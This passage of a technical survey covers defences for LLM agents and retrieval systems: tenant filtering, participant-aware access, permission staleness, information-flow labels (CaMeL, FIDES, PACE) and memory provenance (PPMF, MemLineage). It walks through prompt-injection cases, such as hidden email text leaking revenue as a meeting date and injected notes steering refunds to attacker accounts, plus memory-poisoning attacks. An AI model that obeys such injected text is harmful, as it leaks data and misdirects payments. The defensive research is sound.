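Arceo and Narsing assume that the login system identifies each tenant correctly and that every document has the right owner's label. Under those assumptions a correct filter can't leak, so the zeros are expected. The study is better evidence that, without a filter, a search that ranks only by relevance will nearly always return another tenant's documents to someone who asks about their contents.

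The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, with 14 spent contacting the login server, about 5 finding the tenant's document store and less than 1 evaluating the policy. The model took 3 to 7 seconds to respond, so Dana wouldn't notice the check. Running the loop on the server added much more time, about 3 seconds per request, and with many simultaneous users the client-side versions handled roughly twice as many requests. The researchers waited for complete responses, and they expect that streaming the text would make the delay less noticeable.

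A further test examined late filtering in larger collections. The database in the study, sqlite-vec, couldn't filter during the search, so OGX fetched five times as many passages as it needed and removed the forbidden ones. Nothing leaked, but recall (the share of the correct passages that the search found) collapsed:

| Passages in the collection | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
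| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Arceo and Narsing attribute this to other tenants' passages crowding out the permitted ones, and they recommend databases that filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. Late filtering does lower recall, but the size of the drop is suspicious because recall falls in exact proportion as the collection grows. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since the same figures would appear if 5% of the collection always counted as correct and the search could return only five passages. Xu and colleagues' measurements are a better guide to how much late filtering degrades retrieval.

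The client can't safely do the checking, even though the second row of the leakage table had no leaks. The test client always called the search with the check, but a modified client could skip it, as with any check on Dana's own computer, and nearly every probe would leak again. Arceo and Narsing therefore prefer to run the whole loop on the server, where the client supplies the question but doesn't control how the search runs. A smaller change is enough to protect retrieval alone. The search service can refuse any request without a verified user and apply that user's filter itself, wherever the loop runs. The firm would then avoid most of the 3-second delay, but it would have to protect its other tools separately.

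### Conversations with more than one reader

Filtering by Dana's permissions is not enough if someone else will read the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, illustrate this with an email assistant:

1. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date.
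2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox, as it is allowed to, and finds that the revenue is 7 million dollars.
4. It drafts a reply that proposes 7 May.
5. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it, and Bob learns the figure.

Every document in this attack was one that Alice could read. A filter that looks for confidential text in the reply would find only a date. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the system must check everyone involved before a passage enters the context. If U is the set of people who will read the result, the condition becomes

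relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit for every u in U

If Alice copies Charlie into the email, Charlie must have permission too. In a jointly written document, everyone who can read the document must have permission, including people who aren't editing it at the time.

For example, when Dana asks the support assistant to email the buyer of order 1182, the context may include the buyer's own order and North's public refund policy, but must not include North's internal notes on suspected fraud. The email tool can then send only information the buyer is already allowed to see, no matter how the delivery note influences the wording. Limiting who can receive the email would not by itself keep the fraud notes out of it.

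The drawback is that the permitted set shrinks with each participant, and an outsider such as the buyer may have access to very few of the documents Dana can read. Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if Alice explicitly consents to using a document that Bob can't read. Such a request is easier to judge than a finished draft because it can name the document on Project X's revenue, but Alice may still approve requests out of habit. A fully automatic assistant has nobody to ask, so it must leave the document out.

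The system also needs a list of who is present. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* derives this list from the identities of the people connected to the conversation, so nobody has to maintain it by hand.

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to fine-tuning, which means further training a model on a company's own documents. Nobody can filter a document out of a trained model for one user, so a person may use the model only if they may read everything in its training data. A model trained on both North's and South's archives would be off limits to both Dana and Lee. The researchers therefore look for a large set of documents that a large group of people may all read in full. Finding the largest combination exactly is computationally hard, so they use a shortcut. They take each existing access list, collect all the documents open to everyone on it, and add anyone else who may read them all.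 Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, its product for training models on company data.

### Permission copies that go stale

A filter inside the index is fast because it uses a copy of the permissions, but that copy can be out of date. If each passage has a label that lists its readers, withdrawing Dana's access means changing the label on every passage in North's order archive. Until the last label is changed, Dana can still find some of the orders.

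A better label identifies the archive instead of listing its readers. The application then looks up which archives Dana may read at each search, so the change at noon affects only one record. OGX similarly builds its filter from the user's current attributes. But if the application takes those attributes from a login token issued at 11:50, they won't reflect the noon change. A document that moves to another archive still needs new labels.

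*Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's permission system, the classic treatment of this problem. The system stored more than two trillion permission records for services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube, with copies in more than 30 locations. The copies make checks fast, but they can lag behind the latest change. The engineers' main concern was what they call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose North removes Dana from the archive at noon, and a colleague adds new orders at 12:05. Dana should never see those orders, but a server that still has the 11:59 permissions would show them.

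Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which encodes a time:

1. When the colleague saves the new orders, the application asks Zanzibar whether the colleague may change the archive. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie.
2. The application stores the zookie with the new content.
3. When Dana searches, the application sends the zookie with its permission check.
4. Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the zookie. These include the change at noon, so the check fails.

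For older content, the zookie may date from before noon. Zanzibar may use a slightly old copy for speed, so Dana might briefly still be able to read yesterday's orders. If that is unacceptable, the application can keep the zookie that Zanzibar returned for the change at noon and send it with later checks.

Search loads such a system heavily because one page of results can require tens to hundreds of checks. Zanzibar can list everyone who has access to an object, which lets a service build a search index that includes permissions, and it can stream later changes to the service. Individual checks are also fast. In one week of December 2018, the median check time stayed at or below about 3 milliseconds, and 95% of checks finished within about 11 milliseconds.

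Xu and colleagues measured the delay in Milvus, a vector database. After they marked a passage as hidden, searches under the two weaker consistency settings could still return it for about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Under the two stronger settings, no completed search returned a hidden passage in any batch of 200 trials. These results come from a single run on one machine, so a large installation could be slower. When the application checked each result against a separate, authoritative record, the passage disappeared from the results as soon as the record changed.

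These findings support using two filters. The first uses the index's labels to remove most forbidden passages during the search, so that enough permitted ones remain. The application then checks the final five passages against the live permission record, which takes only a few milliseconds with a system like Zanzibar. An outdated label can still hide a document that Dana has just gained access to, but the second check prevents it from disclosing one she can no longer read. The filters don't run when a cache returns an earlier answer, and they don't remove passages that entered the context before noon.

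### Permissions built into the vectors

Some researchers have tried to do without labels by changing the vectors, an approach called geometric access control. A trusted server applies a secret transformation, such as a rotation, to every vector under a given policy. It transforms Dana's question in the same way, so North's passages stay close to the question, while South's, which were transformed differently, move away from it.

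One version adds extra coordinates, called an anchor, to each vector. All vectors under one policy share an anchor, anchors of different policies are at right angles, and M sets the anchor's size. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, show that the similarity between a question and a passage becomes

- at least (M² − 1) / (1 + M²) if they share a policy, and
- at most 1 / (1 + M²) if they don't.

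If M² is greater than 2, every permitted passage therefore ranks above every forbidden one, regardless of topic. But if M is too large, the differences between permitted passages can become too small for the computer to represent. One published program sets M to a billion, which for this reason reduced recall to 0.02 under the most common similarity measure.

Nouyep and colleagues tested three published methods, and a combination of two of them, on medical documents under nine policies. Without protection, every search returned at least one forbidden passage, and about 86% of all returned passages were forbidden. With each of the methods, searches returned no forbidden passages, and the share of available correct passages they found rose from 0.28 to 0.44. Removing forbidden documents before ranking gave the same share.

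But the methods did not keep the vectors secret. The researchers assumed an attacker who had obtained pairs of original and transformed vectors from the target policy with help from the database's operator. With 200 to 400 pairs, the attacker could recover the original vectors well enough to reproduce most search results, and other known attacks can reconstruct text from such vectors. The attacker could also forge a question that the database would treat as coming from an authorised user, which took 500 to 1,800 pairs when the method used a separate secret transformation for each policy. A method that used the same rotation for all policies was weaker, because an attacker could learn the rotation from 200 to 300 pairs under their own policy and then needed only one pair from the target's.

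The database operator could work out which vectors belonged together without any pairs. A standard clustering program recovered the policy groups almost perfectly from the stored vectors but found no trace of them in unprotected vectors. The operator can therefore tell which passages are South's from the same separation that keeps them out of Dana's results.

Dana couldn't carry out the forgery just by typing questions into the assistant, because it also requires sending vectors straight to the database. Nouyep and colleagues present it as a test of how much protection remains once an attacker has such access, and they know of no commercial product that uses the programs they tested. Still, the transformation fails as a capability, which has to be unforgeable, because someone can learn it from a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a trusted server authenticate each transformed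 question before it reaches the database. That server must already know which policies Dana may use in order to choose the transformation, so the method still depends on an ordinary permission record being up to date at noon.

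## Tracing data from its source to a tool's arguments

An assistant restricted to data Dana may read and tools Dana may use can still send money to the wrong person. One weak point is the refund tool's optional field for the receiving account. Suppose someone at the delivery address who isn't the buyer leaves a note in the record of order 1182, asking for refunds to go to account 7731. If the assistant copies that number into the refund call, the order and amount still match Dana's request, and the number itself doesn't show who supplied it.

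The policy gate therefore needs a record of where each argument came from. AgentCap does a simple version of this by rejecting protected arguments that only untrusted text supports. Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, is more general. The application labels each piece of data when it arrives and carries the label through every later step. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) treats permission to act and permission for data to flow as separate requirements, and both must be met. Each request can also set a minimum trust level for the data it uses. A person's approval to send sensitive data to a recipient doesn't raise that data's trust level.

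### Integrity and confidentiality labels

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the usual rules for combining them:

| Label | Rule when data mix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Untrusted if any part is untrusted | Dana's request (trusted) and the note (untrusted) give untrusted |
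| Confidentiality | Only people who may read every part | A policy open to Dana and the buyer, and fraud notes open to Dana and a manager, give Dana only |

If a value z derives from x and y, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔, the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

Two policies then cover most tool calls. The integrity policy allows a call that changes something only if the decision to make the call and every argument that matters are trusted. This stops the refund to account 7731. The confidentiality policy allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient has permission to read the data. It wouldn't stop an injection from triggering a call, but it limits what the call could disclose.

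A label describes what may have influenced a value, so a value labelled trusted can still be false. For example, an account number from North's own records can be out of date. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in LLM agents, similarly distinguishes data that influenced a decision from data that supports it.

### CaMeL's plan and tags

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between a planning model and a reading model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

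1. The planning model receives Dana's request but no retrieved text. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an account number.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and any value computed from it inherits the tags.
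5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call.

A plan for Dana's refund might look like this:

```
order   = read_order("1182")
account = ask_reader("Which account gets the refund?", order)
refund("1182", 40, account)
```

The note can change only the value of `account`. It can't add a step because the planning model never receives it. Without the tags, the interpreter would follow the plan and pay the stranger. The tags show that `account` came from the order record, so a policy can require an account from the payment service's own records instead.

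The CaMeL paper calls these tags "capabilities" and defines them as "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships" (quoted in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). Such a tag describes a value's history but, unlike a classical capability, grants no rights. A separate policy determines what the application may do with the value. A refund could need both a classical capability for the order and a tagged account number.

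CaMeL applies its policies while the plan runs, so a long task may fail at the last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. One of its rules forbids sending money if untrusted data could affect the recipient or the amount. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. In Dana's case, the repaired plan could look up the account that paid for the order.

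### Branches and handovers

Untrusted data can still influence which part of a plan runs. If the plan says to refund damaged goods and otherwise ask for a photograph, whoever wrote the note can trigger the refund by mentioning damage. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a breach, because the plan already contained both branches. *SPA* (2026) is stricter and adds the label of the surrounding control flow to each step. Every step inside a loop over an untrusted list then becomes untrusted, even if its own arguments are trusted.

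A more serious problem arises when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. In the applicant database, they hid an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as the user's request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

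Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately and keeps the tags on the data. They tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without any defence. Because the researchers switched off all policies on data, the results show how well a fixed plan works, not whether the tags would have caught account 7731.

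CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, where a coordinator delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code that handles tool results it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add the exact format of every result to the tool descriptions to get reasonable performance.

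### FIDES and hidden variables

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns the order record, FIDES hides only the fields that would make the context's label more restrictive. The model sees the order number and date, but in place of the note it sees the name of a variable. It then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the contents.
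- It can have an isolated model answer a question about the contents.
- It can open the variable, which makes the context untrusted and restricts later calls.

The system can limit the isolated model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to a choice from a short list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planning model read it. For example, the assistant could ask whether the note reports damage and choose its next step based on the answer. A free-text answer would remain fully restricted.

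Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts in the table exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged. Task completion was measured without attacks and is an unweighted average across the four simulated environments.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
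| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the attacks, and hiding variables recovered some of the lost work. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were by design. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

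The result of zero successful attacks depends heavily on the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had missed. A company doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, and some attacks got past AgentCap through unlabelled fields.

### PACE's check on effects

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) lets the model read everything and runs two checks just before each tool call. Before these checks, it freezes the call's arguments and compares them with values the application has already seen, which links each argument to its origin in a graph.

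The path check searches the graph for a route from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it proposes the least disruptive way to cut the route, which is often to block the call. The effect check lists what the call would do and compares this with a permission that ordinary code derived from the user's authenticated request. That permission is a capability in the classical sense, with limits on the resource, arguments, budget and expiry. Dana's request doesn't mention account 7731, so the effect check should refuse the refund even if PACE failed to track where the number came from.

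PACE could lose track of protected values fairly easily, because it detects copies of them and a fixed set of encodings, but not a paraphrase, a translation or a value split into pieces.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. These are their AgentDojo results, with the success rate of the most effective type of attack followed by the share of tasks completed:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
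|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48% / 63% | 0.3% / 35% | 0% / 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 76% | 28% / 60% | 5% / 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% / 74% | 36% / 57% | 8% / 72% |

Across all eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. An adaptive search on 30 targets outside the user's authority succeeded on 21 without a defence and on none with PACE, though with so few targets the true success rate with PACE could be as high as 11%.

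The figures for rival systems need more caution. On WASP, a set of web tasks, Li and colleagues report that attacks on the Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time without a defence and 40% with FIDES. Blocking calls shouldn't double the attack rate, so they may not have configured FIDES well. The same may be true of CaMeL, whose attack success rates of 28% and 36% are far above any that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured, although the attacks and models also differed.

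An ablation, in which the researchers switched parts of PACE on and off, is more informative. It covered 1,167 cases with the Qwen model, and each case ran under all eight combinations of three parts: the path check, the effect check, and a step that can adjust a call at execution instead of refusing it. On the AgentDojo cases, the results included:

| Parts switched on | Attack success | Tasks completed |
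|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| All three | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check stopped attacks mainly by blocking almost everything. On another benchmark, PASB, it reduced attack success only from 41.4% to 31.0%, while the effect check reduced it to zero. Li and colleagues credit the effect check with most of the security gain and the adjustment step with preventing indiscriminate refusals. On one benchmark, these refusals fell from 99.3% with the effect check alone to 1.6% when the adjustment step was added. The results did not show that the full system was more secure than the smaller combinations.

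This suggests that a narrow permission derived from the request protects better than a trace of each argument's history, at least when the request specifies what should happen. However, the effect check also uses some provenance, so the ablation doesn't measure protection without any provenance. The version Li and colleagues tested can restore a call that the path check blocked, so it lacks the full guarantee they prove. PACE also reduced task completion on AgentDyn, another benchmark, from 66.7% to 33.3% on the ablation's cases, but by only about 3 points on the full benchmark.

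None of these tests follows data from its source to the resulting action. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance.

### How labels spread

Ordinary programs can track data precisely because each instruction has known inputs. A model generates each word from its whole context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts mattered. The safe rule is to give everything the model writes the join of all the labels in its context:

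ℓ(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

Once the model has read the delivery note, its whole output is untrusted, including the order number it copied from Dana's message. If it has also read North's fraud notes, it can't email the buyer, even to say that the refund is on its way. Later tool results and any summaries the assistant saves to memory inherit the labels. Labels only become more restrictive, so a long session ends with very few permitted actions. Researchers call this over-labelling or label creep.

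In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could help. The simulation used no language model. It passed labels through random tasks of 20 tool calls, usually shared among five agents, and counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

Direct links between agents worked best. In a star-shaped layout, the coordinator in the middle collects the labels of everything it passes on, and with four sensitive calls this layout did about 5 percentage points worse than direct links. More agents also helped, since each has a separate context, but the number of links to monitor grows quickly, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread of labels without adding links. Labels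 still spread under the best layout, and the paper concludes that systems need a controlled way to relax them.

### Ways to limit the spread

The easiest remedy is to label smaller pieces. If the order record has a single label, one stranger's note makes the whole record untrusted. With a label on each field, as in FIDES, the order number and date stay trusted. But someone has to choose a label for every field, and the benefit disappears once a model reads the fields together.

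CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) delegates reading to a subagent. Unlike CaMeL's reading model, this subagent may use tools, because labels restrict its calls after it has read untrusted text. It returns a labelled value, and the main agent's label doesn't change unless the main agent reads that value.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reads untrusted text in a temporary branch of the conversation, which returns a value in a preset form, such as a number or one of several options, and then disappears. When a check fails, the system also lists what would make the call acceptable, such as a missing earlier step or an approval. On the paper's own 20 multi-step company scenarios, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without these lists. No attacks succeeded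 in any of these versions. In two benchmarks with three models, none succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

Restricting a value's form doesn't make the value true. The branch could safely report that the goods arrived "damaged" or "late", although the writer of the note may be lying. It could also return 7731, which is a valid account number. Kravchenko and colleagues leave it to the company to decide whether a returned value counts as trusted, and the company should not trust a returned value for the receiving account.

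Another approach is to estimate which parts of the context influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies the influential messages and has the model answer again from those alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. This takes extra computation, and it doesn't help when the untrusted message is itself influential.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label, and also considers cases where untrusted text affects a decision without appearing in the result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source. Such scores allow more work than all-or-nothing labels would, but a policy has to set a cut-off, and an attacker can try to stay below it.

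Finally, a person can endorse untrusted data, declaring it fit to use. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built this into Prudentia, an extension of FIDES. In their example, an email contains ten tasks, and endorsing the email takes one decision instead of the ten needed to approve each resulting action. Prudentia also gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening untrusted variables unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of human decisions by a factor of up to 1.9.

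Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers usually measure the drawbacks of these systems. Researchers compare a protected agent that works alone with an unprotected one that may do anything, but many products ask a person to approve each consequential action. Compared with those products, even basic label checks reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion.

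Endorsing a whole email is risky because the person also endorses any instruction hidden in it. It is safer to endorse only the value that's needed. If the buyer really has asked for a different account, the application can show Dana the new account number and where it came from, ask Dana to endorse only that number, and leave the rest of the order record untrusted.

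## What an agent's long-term memory may authorise

Labels on the order record protect Dana's refund only while the assistant is working on it. FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, as Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *Memlineage*. If the assistant saves a note about what it read, a later session gets the note without any record that a stranger supplied part of it.

### How a note enters memory and comes back

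Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a memory into phases. Four of them matter here:

1. **Writing.** The assistant saves something because the user asked it to, because it summarised a conversation, because it came across something on a web page or in a tool result, or because another agent shared it.
2. **Storing.** Software indexes the note and may later merge it with others, shorten it or discard it.
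3. **Recall.** A new request triggers a search, often by similarity, and the best matches enter the context.
4. **Use.** The model plans and calls tools with those notes in its context.

A model often condenses earlier material into a summary or inferred fact, called a derived memory. This can make a claim look more certain than it was. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session, and the wording of the stored note was sometimes more certain than the user's own. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less in later sessions.

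A stored note can also affect what an agent does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored preference that silently fills in the default arguments of a tool call. An old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the search better.

Memory therefore needs three separate capabilities, none of which implies another. A write capability might let the assistant save notes to Dana's own memory but not to the notes that all of North's staff share. A read capability determines which notes can enter the context when Dana is asking. A capability to act determines whether a note may supply a value such as a refund's account number. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction, because approving a write doesn't establish that the stored value is true or that anyone may act on it.

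### Memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to store something that will serve the attacker later. This can take very little access. Lin and colleagues report that AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. MINJA needs only ordinary questions to the agent, and eTAMP needs only a web page that the agent happens to visit.

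Attack success rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. The InjecMEM attack succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the agent recalled the poisoned entry, but in only 35.6% of all cases.

Weeks can pass between the poisoning of an agent's memory and the resulting harm, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time covers only half of the attack.

### How an outside claim becomes Dana's preference

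Suppose a few weeks before the refund, Dana asked the assistant to summarise a courier's guide to damaged parcels. Someone had added a line to the guide saying that refunds for damaged goods go to clearing account 8840. The assistant saved the note "Dana prefers refunds for damaged goods to go to account 8840." Because order 1182 arrived damaged, Dana's refund request brings the note into the context, and the model puts 8840 in the refund tool's optional account field.

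Xu, Xiao and colleagues describe and name this failure in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026). In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor, and the agent stores this as a "user workflow memory". The stored memory keeps the attacker's action but not the record of who proposed it.

The researchers had six small and medium-sized open models summarise material that contained such claims. In test cases derived from AgentDojo, notes by Qwen2.5-3B presented outside content as the user's history, workflow or confirmation 99% of the time, but only 8.3% of the attacks then succeeded. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 100% and 49%. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a memory store is free of misattributed content.

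Text filters performed poorly because condensing the content into notes had removed the suspicious wording. On the researchers' synthetic cases, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, with or without a filter for typical injection phrases. A broader filter for risky content reduced the rate to 20% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. It stopped none of the attacks in a second set of cases, which were written to avoid obvious wording.

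### The non-amplification rule

Xu and colleagues propose that condensing a claim must never increase its authority. If q is a claim in a memory and the observations o are its sources, then

auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o supports q }

A claim therefore has at most the authority of its least authoritative source. The only exception is a confirmation that the platform itself recorded for the same user, target, kind of action and scope. The rule applies to each claim separately, so one sentence from the courier's guide doesn't lower the authority of the other claims in the same summary.

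The levels of authority, from lowest to highest, are:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

Each kind of action then needs a minimum level:

| Kind of action | Minimum level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | External | Search, look up a record |
| Navigation | User history | Open a saved workflow |
| Outside effect | User-confirmed | Send an email, delete a file |
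| Purchase or payment | User-confirmed | Pay at a checkout |
| Credentials | User-confirmed | Change a password |

The researchers built this into a system called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), which works in three steps:

1. When the assistant saves a note, ordinary code records the source according to the channel the material came through. The model writes the text but can't set the source, so adding the words "user-confirmed" to a note achieves nothing.
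2. When the model proposes a call, the code finds the memories that support its arguments, either by their identifiers or by matching values such as account numbers. If several match, the lowest level counts. If the match is unclear, the code considers every memory it recalled.
3. The code compares that level with the minimum for the action, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user to confirm.

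A refund is a payment, and account 8840 came from an external document, so it fails at step 3. A note in which Dana confirmed a different account doesn't change that. The assistant's older note that "Dana usually handles refunds up to 100 euros" can't authorise a refund either, because it ranks no higher than user history even if it comes entirely from Dana's own behaviour. Dana's current request can authorise the refund because it isn't a memory.

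Trusted tools rank low because even their authentic output can contain text written by an outsider. For example, the order database is a trusted tool, but the delivery note in its records is still external text.

### What the firewall's tests showed

PPMF blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the main tests and still allowed the confirmed legitimate ones. One set of attacks came from 629 recorded AgentDojo runs, where zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.5%. These results are not surprising, because the legitimate high-risk cases came with a recorded confirmation and the malicious ones didn't, so a gate that reads the record correctly will separate them.

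The partial versions show why a note's source has to be recorded outside its text and checked by code. When the researchers asked models to mention sources in their notes but left out the gate, attacks on the synthetic cases succeeded 97% of the time with one model's notes and 100% with another's. In another version, a model inferred each note's source from its wording. This blocked every legitimate action when the instructions were strict and let through 98.4% of attacks when they were lenient.

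PPMF therefore depends on that record. When the researchers deleted the provenance of 20% of the memories, PPMF still stopped every attack but also blocked 19% of the legitimate actions. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks succeed, and mislabelling 10% of the risky actions as read-only let 11.2% succeed.

The confirmations in these tests also had no expiry date or limit on the amount, so Dana's approval of an account for one refund might support a later refund. PerMIT, another system that Lin and colleagues describe, ties each confirmation to an exact value and a particular tool, which suits payments better.

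### MemLineage's signatures and family tree

Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the stored labels. Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage, from May 2026, protects them with cryptographic signatures. Each registered writer, such as the user or the agent, has a secret key and signs every entry it writes. The signature covers the text, the trust label and the list of parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the context when the model wrote this one. An append-only log records every entry, so nobody can alter or remove one without being detected.

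Signatures alone wouldn't stop the refund to account 8840. The assistant really did write that note, so its signature is valid. MemLineage therefore also passes labels from parents to children. Its trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and each parent p has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for its influence on the child c. The child's label is

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

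where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If an argument of a sensitive call depends on a memory at level 2 or 3, the gate can refuse the call.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give everything in the context a weight of 1. This never loses a recorded parent, but it causes the same over-labelling as within a single run. A second model can estimate the influence instead, but then labels may disappear over a chain of summaries. Suppose the first summary's weight is 0.9 and each later weight is 0.7 times the one before. With a threshold of 0.3, the fourth summary, at about 0.31, keeps the external label. The fifth, at about 0.22, loses it, so MemLineage treats it as trusted.

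Ouyang and Hou first tested three scripted attacks:

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry with the agent's signature | Outside text that the agent summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The script fixes the agent's behaviour, so the table shows which attacks each mechanism can stop, not how often attacks would work. Tests with live models were small. In one, an agent summarised an outside supplier's document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex then sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, though the true rate could still be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never sent the email, even without a defence.

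The researchers also placed the gate in front of AgentDojo's banking tools and tested six pairs of task and attack. One attack succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with the gate. When they made the agent trust instructions in tool output, all six attacks succeeded without a defence, but still none succeeded with the gate. Signing and storing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds.

By default, MemLineage trusts a derived note with no recorded parents, which is a serious weakness. If the assistant saves the note about account 8840 without listing the courier's guide as a parent, the refund goes through. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that rest on parentless notes, but it also blocks reminders that the user wrote directly. PPMF treats missing provenance as "unknown" and refuses the payment, which is the better default for an application that moves money. Signatures like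 MemLineage's could protect the provenance records PPMF relies on.

### Memory that several people share

North's refund team might want the assistant to remember, for everyone, that one supplier's parcels often arrive damaged. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent frameworks either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent a separate store, so agents can't learn from one another.

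A user field in the database doesn't solve this by itself. Neo4j's documentation page *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that storing a user identifier with a memory doesn't automatically filter every read. One of Neo4j's message searches accepts a session identifier but doesn't filter by it, so a developer who supplied one could easily believe that the search kept Dana's and Lee's conversations separate.

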